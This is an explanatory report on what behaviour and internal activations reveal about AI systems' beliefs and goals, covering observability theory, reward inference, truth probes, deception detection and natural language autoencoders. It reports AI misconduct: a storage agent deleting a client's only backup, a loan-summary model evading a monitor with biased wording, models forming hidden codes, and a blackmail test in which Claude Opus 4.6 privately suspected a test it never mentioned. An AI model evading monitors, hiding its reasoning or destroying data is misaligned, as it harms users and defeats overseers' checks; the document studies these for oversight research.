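Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked a similar question about systems whose state is a list of continuously varying numbers. He called such a system observable if its outputs over some period determine its starting state. For a linear system, there is an exact test. Let x be the state, a list of n numbers, and let y be what the observer measures:

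xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ, yₜ = C xₜ

The matrix A describes how the state changes at each step, and C describes how the measurement depends on the state. The successive outputs are Cx₀, CAx₀, CA²x₀ and so on, which give the observer a set of linear equations for the n unknown numbers in the initial state x₀. These equations have a unique solution exactly when the stacked matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ have n linearly independent rows. The observer must know A and C. Known inputs don't affect the test, because the observer can subtract their effects.

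Suppose that a system has two variables, u and v, and that the observer measures only u:

uₜ₊₁ = 0.5uₜ, vₜ₊₁ = uₜ + 0.9vₜ, yₜ = uₜ

The output halves at every step, whatever the value of v. C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.5, 0), which is a multiple of C, so there is only one independent row for two unknowns. The outputs would be the same whether v started at 5 or at 5,000. Resetting the system doesn't help, because v doesn't affect the output in any run.

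Now let v have a small effect on u, so that uₜ₊₁ = 0.5uₜ + 0.2vₜ. If u starts at 8 and v at 5, the first two outputs are 8 and 5. The observer can work out that v started at (5 − 0.5 × 8)/0.2 = 5. Nobody measures v in either system, but the observer can calculate it in the second because it affects u, which the observer measures.

Neural networks are not linear, so this test doesn't apply directly to a language model. Still, if some feature of a model affected no output under any input, behavioural tests would miss it for the same reason. If the observer is watching every output, it is reasonable to say that such a feature doesn't matter, though later training could give it a role. If the observer sees only an agent's messages, a variable with no effect on them could still affect the commands the agent issues.

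### Many mechanisms behind one behaviour

An observer who has Moore's table or Kalman's matrices knows how the system works and lacks only its current state. An outsider examining an AI system usually lacks such a description too. This makes the problem harder, because Moore proved that for any finite set of experiments on a machine, there is a different machine that would have given the same results, although further experiments would distinguish the two.

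Even unlimited experiments on a system's behaviour cannot settle which mechanism produces it. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies simulated worlds built for testing AI agents, so the hidden states it describes are the simulation's, not the agent's. Like the brain in a vat in the philosophical thought experiment, the agent knows only what comes back when it acts, and worlds that work quite differently can look identical to it. But the mathematics covers any system whose outputs depend probabilistically on past and present inputs and never on future ones, so it also applies to an examiner who can only exchange messages with an AI.

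Rosas and colleagues assume that the output probabilities are known exactly for every sequence of inputs. A model can always reproduce these probabilities by using the complete history of inputs and outputs as its hidden state. The model can be made smaller by merging any two histories that lead to the same probabilities for all future outputs, whatever inputs come next. The merged model is the smallest one whose state contains only information from the past, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

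Unlimited behavioural evidence can identify which differences in a system's history still affect what it will do, which is more than sceptics about such evidence might expect. It can't give a representationalist everything they want, because a real system may keep information it never uses, or may produce the same behaviour in an entirely different way.

The paper also considers running a model backwards, from a bad outcome to the states that led to it. This can be done one step at a time only if the probabilities of the earlier state depend on the later state and the action just before it, and not on any other actions. Moore's machine fails this condition. If it is in state 4 after input 0, it must have come from state 1 or state 3. If the input before that was 0, state 3 is ruled out, and if it was 1, state 1 is ruled out, so an investigator needs to know that input too. For systems like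 this, working out how probable each earlier state was can require the full record rather than just the final state and the last input.

### One behaviour, opposite goals

Inferring goals raises a further problem, because a system's behaviour depends on both its goals and how well it pursues them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer trying to infer a person's preferences. To make this as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation.

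The observer wants to split this complete pattern of behaviour, π, into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some fitting pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given.

That planner is a cheat, but some less obvious pairs fit too. For any planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with the negative of it. Then

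(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Any behaviour that fits a rational agent with reward R also fits an anti-rational agent with reward −R. For example, a chess program that wins every game may want to win and be very good at chess, or it may want to lose and be so bad at getting what it wants that it always picks the move most likely to win. The program would make the same move in every position either way, so we can't find out which is true by resetting it or running new tests.

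Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the second story is barely more complicated than the first, because turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs to the program. Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simpler explanations, therefore doesn't support the objection most people would make, that the second story is needlessly complicated.

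Some absurd pairs are also about as short as the shortest pair that fits. One combines the planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. Applying the shortest fitting pair's planner to its reward yields π, and a few more lines of code turn π into either of these absurd pairs, so neither can be much longer than the shortest.

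The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, since someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name. Given a suitable language, it has been proved that simplicity cannot be used to choose between a pair and its opposite, and that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length. The claim that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, based on how much detail it takes to specify human irrationality. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the reason the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

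People nevertheless often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity looks like one of these. An interpretationist can accept this, since on that view charity is part of what it is to have a desire. This is more of a problem for a representationalist, because on that view there is a fact about what the system wants, and a charitable interpretation could be wrong about it.

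### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The usual remedy is to assume that the agent is rational, or close to it. Economists who study decisions over time make this assumption, as do computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption can be very useful when it is roughly true, as it presumably is for most travellers choosing a route. One team used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and its route recommendations improved by 16–24%.

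Even perfect rationality leaves some slack. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for agents that choose nearly optimally in a known environment. Observers can add to the reward any term of the form

Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

without changing the behaviour it predicts. Here Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and β is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later. The agent gets a bonus in each situation and, on average, pays for the next bonus in advance. Over a whole run everything cancels except the first bonus, which none of its choices can affect. More data from the same environment won't remove this ambiguity, but data from other environments can. Rawat and Rust report that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to fix the rewards up to a constant.

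This ambiguity is mild compared with the one between R and −R. The bigger risk is that the assumption of rationality is false. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on observers who assume the wrong link between goals and behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that the rewards such observers infer are almost always wrong. Hong and colleagues found that when actions can vary continuously, even tiny errors about this link can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the standard assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

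Schwarzer and colleagues propose replacing assumptions about rationality with examples. They collect behaviour from tasks where the reward is known and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. In simulated robot-arm tasks, this worked even when the demonstrations were poor, to the extent that they contained information about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because the known rewards are the kind of extra input they say is needed. The method also assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples.

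This last condition is difficult to meet for AI systems. Engineers know which reward they used in training, but not whether the system adopted it as a goal, which is usually the point in dispute. A collection of agents with reliably labelled goals would therefore be hard to assemble, and an agent with an unexpected goal might resemble none of them.

### What a competent agent's behaviour says about its beliefs

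Suppose we know an agent's goal and that it is competent, and ask only what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI acts on some model of causes and effects, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's decisions where we have observed it, and that the AI maximises a utility we can measure. Even these generous assumptions leave much about its beliefs undetermined.

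In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, and it has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all of the AI's experience equally well. Under one, the first treatment would now succeed for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's past behaviour doesn't reveal which model it has, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

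Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of models it could have. This is sometimes enough to rule out a dangerous action. But if the AI learns that something has changed without learning what, its past behaviour can't rule out any action.

An AI's beliefs about what would have happened in other circumstances are especially hard to infer from its behaviour. On one definition, a decision is fair if the same person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer could never conclude from behaviour alone that it meant to be unfair. An observer can only put bounds on an AI's beliefs about harm, meaning whether someone would have been better off had it decided differently.

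All of this depends on knowing the utility. If the AI is pursuing a stand-in, and we know nothing about how the stand-in relates to what we measure, we can't infer anything from its behaviour about what it would do in a new environment. If the two usually agree, some looser bounds still hold.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a more encouraging result, a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an observer can learn an agent's world model from its behaviour if the agent is robust, meaning roughly that it keeps doing well when its environment changes. In the medical example, an AI that reliably chose well under every change to patients' blood pressure would reveal which causal model it had, because the two models recommend different treatments.

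### What a single answer gives away

Most people who use a language model read one answer and decide whether to trust it, without observing the model across many environments. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) ask whether a supervisor who sees only the text can distinguish an answer based on knowledge from a plausible invention. In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The honest response is to report the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't.

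The first theorem assumes that the model's response depends only on the question. A model that is honest with an error rate of at most ε must give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the world where the study exists, and decline with probability at least 1 − ε in the world where it doesn't. But the model behaves identically in both worlds, so these two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Honesty requires them to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so the model can't keep its error rate below 0.5 in both worlds.

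The proof is valid, but it seems to be more about ignorance than observation, since a person with no information about whether the study existed would be in the same position. But real models often have some information, because a study that exists may have appeared in their training data.

The second theorem is closer to the supervisor's problem. It assumes that the model can consult documents but that the supervisor lacks the resources to check a certain invented answer in either world. The supervisor sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training on that reward cannot make the model give the answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding a second supervisor who sees only what the first passes on doesn't help. However, the theorem doesn't account for generalisation. A model might learn to decline on questions that are easy to check and then also decline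 on questions that are hard to check.

How much the text gives away in practice is an empirical question. Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four fairly small models. Half of the questions had known answers, and the rest concerned such things as nonexistent people and fictional diseases. The length of the response separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.63, because inventions tended to be wordier, and no combination of text features did better than 0.70. Text is thus a weak guide, though not the useless one that the theorems assume. (Asking the models how confident they were gave results worse than chance.)

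The supervisor can do somewhat better with one extra measurement, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one token and rises as the probability spreads out. It reached an AUC of 0.757. When the supervisor could check 30% of the responses, choosing them by entropy raised overall accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, while choosing them by length raised it to 87.6%. Mason and Anand argue that ordinary training gives a model no way to adjust its entropy separately from its correctness, but they leave open whether training aimed at defeating the measure would succeed.

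Entropy failed badly on citations. The models invented references fluently, with low entropy, and produced real ones with higher entropy, so the measure flagged the real references more often. Refusals are another problem, since a model trained to say that it doesn't know can do so with as little entropy as when it states a familiar fact. Entropy measures how certain the model is about its next token, not whether it has grounds for what it writes.

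Mason and Anand treat entropy as something the provider has to export. But an examiner who can rerun the model from the same text could estimate it from outputs alone, by counting how often each token comes next. Mason and Anand mention a related method by Kuhn and colleagues, who sample several answers to one question and group them by meaning. The examiner can therefore recover some of what a single answer doesn't show by going back and trying again, which is also how one can recover the starting state of Moore's machine. Reruns won't reveal a difference between two inner states that give every possible continuation the same probability.

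## Reading states from internal activity with probes

Two inner states that give every continuation the same probability can still differ in their activations. An examiner with access to the network can look for that difference, usually with a probe. Much of the work on probes concerns truth. If a language model has beliefs, it presumably treats some statements as true and others as false, and a probe might detect that distinction in its activations.

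### How to train a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use linear probes, the simplest kind. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect statements and label them as true ("The city of Paris is in France.") or false.
2. Run the network on each statement and record its activations at one chosen layer, for the last token. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so the activations for "The" cannot depend on "France", while those for the final full stop can depend on the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the study, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers per statement.
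3. Fit the probe. Let h be the list for one statement and μ the average list over all the training statements. The probe has a weight for each number, and w is the list of these weights. It computes

p(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

To compute w·(h − μ), multiply each number in h − μ by its weight in w and add the results. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w so that true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0.

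4. Test the probe on statements that played no part in the training.

The last step is essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly when it has fewer examples than weights, even if the labels are random. Only success on new statements shows that the probe found something real in the activations. For simple facts about cities, Poulis and colleagues got an AUC close to 1 from the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards.

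The company in the storage case could train a similar probe by labelling folders according to whether a backup exists and recording the agent's activations just before it decides what to delete. If the probe then classified the client's folder as having no backup, that would be evidence against the claim that the agent didn't know the backup was missing.

### Why detection is not use

A probe's high score, even on new examples, doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects, because the probe is a separate program and the network may not perform the same calculation.

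A simple example shows how much the activations that help a probe detect a state can differ from those the network uses to represent it. Suppose that activation a is higher for true statements but noisy, and that activation b contains the same noise but no information about truth. The best probe computes a − b, which cancels the noise, so it gives b as much weight as a. Someone who read the probe's weights as a map of where the network represents truth would wrongly conclude that b represents it.

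Real models behave somewhat like this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in activation space, from one that corrects for noise, as a − b does, to the plain difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They used each direction to detect truth, and also added it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To make the comparison fair, they let every direction disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In three models from different developers, the directions that changed behaviour most lay closer to the plain difference than the directions that detected truth best. They found the same for whether a review was positive or negative, and the gap appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

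### Probes on random networks

A probe can also succeed mostly because of its input rather than anything the network has computed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis ran a huge number of comparisons without correcting for how many would succeed by chance, so some spots in the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotional situations.

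The equivalent of a dead salmon in AI research is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several popular methods have nevertheless produced plausible findings about such networks:

- Feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for the output, can give maps that still look sensible after researchers randomise the weights.
- Probes have recovered linguistic information from random networks with high accuracy.
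- Sparse autoencoders have found features that look interpretable.
- Searches for circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a task) and for simpler algorithms inside a network have also produced explanations of random networks, even though these methods rely on interventions.

Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with "terrible" and use them to pick out negative film reviews. In the storage case, if folders with backups tended to have "copy" in their names, a probe could score well even if the agent had worked out nothing about backups.

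The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and ask how often they do as well as the real one. If T is the score on the real network and T₁, …, T_B are the scores on B random copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random copies rarely match the real network. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

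The paper applied this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer. However, the test could not distinguish the trained network from its random copies at any layer, although the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that a model's activations encode where places are, which this report earlier treated as evidence that models represent more than relations between tokens. A related experiment used a much smaller model, Pythia-160m, and randomised its layers but kept its trained embeddings. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. The trained layers improved on the random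 ones only slightly, though the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. The model had still learned some geography from text, because the embeddings are themselves a product of training. But most of what the probe found in later layers was already present in the embeddings, so the result only weakly supports the idea that the layers build a map.

As a control, researchers can randomise all the weights, randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a copy of the model from partway through training. These controls test for different problems, so the paper recommends that researchers report which one they chose.

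### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early truth probes failed on negated sentences, but this was easy to miss. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and got impressive results when they tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who later proposed the four criteria for belief, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three late layers, where guessing would score about 50%.

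| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences on a new subject | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences, after training on plain sentences about other subjects | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, after training on their plain versions and on negated sentences about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

If the probes had ignored the word "not", their accuracy on negated facts would have been about 19%, which is 100% minus their accuracy on plain ones. They scored higher than that but below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so they were probably responding to a mixture of features that correlated with truth in the training sentences. Adding negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy to only 53% to 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had not found a representation of truth.

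Newer work is more encouraging. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0, but that the problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that flips when a sentence contains "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a direction that works for both kinds of sentence explained about 10%. The two explained similar amounts at layer 12, and the general direction explained more in deeper layers. The network seems to process the effect of "not" over several layers, so a probe on an early layer reads its activity before that processing is complete.

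That can't be the whole explanation for the 2023 failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of their model. Other factors may have contributed, since LLaMA 30b was an older model, the sentences covered more varied subjects, and the probes were small multi-layer networks that could fit more complicated patterns.

Probing is more difficult with complex statements. Poulis and colleagues also used sums with several steps and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes could detect the truth of these only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to tasks that needed several steps. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probes found. Working out that a folder has no backup means comparing it with many others, which is more like counting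 cities than recalling where Paris is, so a probe trained on simple geographical facts would be a poor way to find out whether the storage agent had registered this.

Part of the difficulty may come from classifying every statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on 16 models and found that ordinary two-way probes did moderately well on the last token but much worse when applied to the activations for every token. A probe that also allowed for statements that are neither true nor false did well in both settings and transferred better to new data. Adding its truth direction to the activations also changed the models' outputs most, with a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the plain difference between averages. By contrast, Sadeghi and Becker found that directions near the plain difference worked best, but they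 didn't test this three-way probe, so a better probe may partly close the gap between detecting truth and changing behaviour.

### Testing the criteria for belief

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to, and on individual attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer to move information between tokens.

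Large models did well on accuracy, since their activations distinguished true statements from false ones. They also did well on use, because pushing the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behavior. For uniformity, training probes on varied data produced directions that worked consistently across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which the study measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads.

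Mendozza and Søgaard take this as support for the view that language models can have beliefs, at least on undemanding theories such as minimal functionalism. The result for use matters most here because it answers the objection that a probe may find information the network ignores. Moderate coherence is a serious weakness, because if a model marks a statement as true but doesn't reliably mark its negation as false, it is hard to say what the model believes, even if it is accurate on average.

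*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines how sharply 16 models separate what is true from what merely sounds like a fact. It uses two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others are about invented things that should appear nowhere in the training data, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

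The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. When they retrained it with invented statements counted as true, it no longer classed up to 32.7% of the actually true statements as true. Counting fictional statements as true had a much smaller effect. In a parallel experiment without probes, they put 100 invented statements before a question about a true one, and the models no longer accepted up to 36.3% of the true statements they had accepted before.

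Only the experiment with questions shows a model changing its answers. In the probe experiment, the network's activations for "The city of Surat is located in India" stayed the same, and only the probe changed. The losses show that true statements lie close to invented ones in activation space, so small labelling decisions can move the boundary between them, but not that a model gave up a belief. The shifting boundary is still a practical problem for an agent working on a company's private files, since most of the names it deals with will be as unfamiliar as Norminsk.

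### Detecting deception without reliable labels

Truth probes can be trained on statements whose truth is undisputed, such as "Paris is in France". A deception probe needs examples labelled by what was going on inside the model, which is what the probe is supposed to find out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

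Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without knowing what its owner thinks. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide something, or just have learned a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but we can't tell from the summaries alone.

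Role-play causes a different problem for labeling deception. One honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also wrote stage directions, such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing a story. When asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying, so it would be risky to label this answer as deception.

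A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to admit that it wasn't, but telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop the characters from the honesty test. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, in which case calling itself Qwen was honest. An experimenter who assumed it still believed it was Gemini would have labelled that answer a lie.

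They consider five ways round these problems:

- Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Such examples are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish that the model believed the opposite of what it wrote.
- They could take labels from written reasoning. An explicit plan to deceive is good evidence, but a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to spot deceptive wording, and may miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.
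- They could train a chosen belief into a model, for instance with documents that treat it as fact. This sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, and checking whether it worked raises the original problem again.
- They could study deception that arises naturally in more realistic tasks, where there are more actions to learn from but also more rival explanations.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on serious ones. They may well do so, but without labelled examples of serious cases nobody can check.

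The underlying problem is that the same action fits many combinations of belief and desire. We can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety, but a language model's desires are as uncertain as its beliefs. Smith and colleagues favour an interpretationist view, on which the labels have to come from how the model acts in a range of situations, and a probe can at best be a shortcut to them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also argue that matching internal features to beliefs and desires is too fragile on its own. A representationalist would agree that the labels are hard to get, but would deny that behaviour determines them.

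Even with perfect labels, a probe might fail on new cases, because it works only if they have something internal in common with the cases it was trained on. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having any internal feature for that kind of attack, since it finds each move through a separate search. Deception could likewise be a real pattern in a system's behavior with no single internal cause for a probe to detect.

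Smith and colleagues still think that strategic deception is detectable in principle, partly because an agent's actions can contradict its words. The storage company could produce reliable labels for ignorance by running the agent in copies of the storage where nothing reveals whether a backup exists. Knowledge is harder to label, because the agent might not register that a file list shows no backup. But if the agent backed up such folders whenever copying was free, that would be good evidence that it had registered the missing backups. To distinguish indifference from score-seeking, the company would need to know what the agent wanted, and it has no equivalent of an animal's need for food to rely on.

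## Translating internal activity into words

A probe detects only what its designers chose beforehand. In the storage case, a probe for missing backups could show that the agent had registered that it was deleting the only copy. But if the agent had mixed up two clients with similar names, a probe would reveal this only if someone had already thought of that mistake and collected labelled examples of it. Investigators often don't know what to look for, so researchers have built tools that describe an activation without being given a specific target.

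The sparse autoencoder was an early tool of this kind. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into another form and then tries to rebuild the input from it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training rewards rebuilding each activation accurately and discourages using many directions at once, so nearly all of an activation's weights f are zero. The directions come without names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and guess what it stands for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. The dictionary may also lack an entry for the concept an investigator needs.

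### From an activation to a description and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary English. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Each round of training has four steps:

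1. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation h itself in place of one of the prompt's tokens.
2. It writes a description of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor reads the description, without access to h, and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The training algorithm measures the squared distance between h and ĥ. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and it uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to smaller distances.

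The rebuilding error takes the place of an answer key. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The team reports the error as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

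At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So the team first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point. This training brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and training the two models together then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

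### Why a false description can rebuild well

A description only has to give the reconstructor enough information to rebuild the activation, so it can be false or even unreadable. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising, which suggests that the two models had developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their finished systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

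*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more worrying result. In an artificial setting where the experimenters knew what was true, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently came to rely on false wording as a code. But a publicly released pair, based on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, rebuilt activations from the gist of a description.

A description can score well even if it misstates the detail on which a case depends. Suppose that one component of the storage agent's activation encodes whether a backup exists, with equal and opposite values for yes and no, and accounts for 1% of the variation. If a description got only this fact backwards, the reconstruction would be off by twice the size of the component. The squared error would be four times the component's share, or 4% of the variation, so the description would score 0.96. If it left out backups and got everything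 else right, it would score 0.99. Training therefore favours omitting the fact over misstating it, but only slightly, and real descriptions are so far from perfect that an error of this size would be easy to miss.

The verbaliser can also add details that the activation doesn't encode. Because it is a language model, it may be able to infer from an activation about deleting old files that a backup probably exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Probes and sparse autoencoders perform much simpler calculations and have less capacity to add such details.

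### How often the descriptions are right

The team ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, then used a smaller Claude model to pick out checkable claims in the resulting descriptions and judge whether they were true. A substantial share of the claims were false, and further training did not reduce that share. The false claims were usually still close to the text's subject. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

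Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These patterns help a reader decide what to trust, but they come from claims that anyone can check by reading the text. There is no comparable check on claims about what the model believed or intended, so their error rate is unknown.

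In five further tests, the researchers knew what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions revealed more of it as training went on, although on one test accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the whole text would probably do well on all five, so these tests don't show that the descriptions reveal anything hidden. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a harder standard, that descriptions should reveal knowledge a model can't or won't state when asked. One task is to identify which of nine native languages a writer speaks from an essay in English. As a control, the experimenters also asked the model each question directly, in 32 phrasings.

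Interventions provide another kind of evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the descriptions of its internal activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house". The rabbit in the description therefore corresponded to something that affected the model's next line, though the edit was a crude and unreliable way to change the plan.

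### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoder to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One safety test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

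To find out how common this was, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned being in a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

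Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief. The number of flags rose when they added a direction associated with testing to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting test questions to sound like requests from real users also tended to reduce the flags, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

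These results make it likely that the descriptions track something related to testing, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. The verbaliser can detect a testing direction added to the activations, but this doesn't show what role that direction plays in the model. The grading was also generous in places. A description that mentioned a "GPQA-style question", after a well-known science benchmark, counted as awareness of being tested. But a model could recognise that kind of question without believing it is being tested, just as a tutor can recognise an old exam question without believing they are sitting the exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

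Other findings from the audit had independent support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to look for a fault in the training data, where they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

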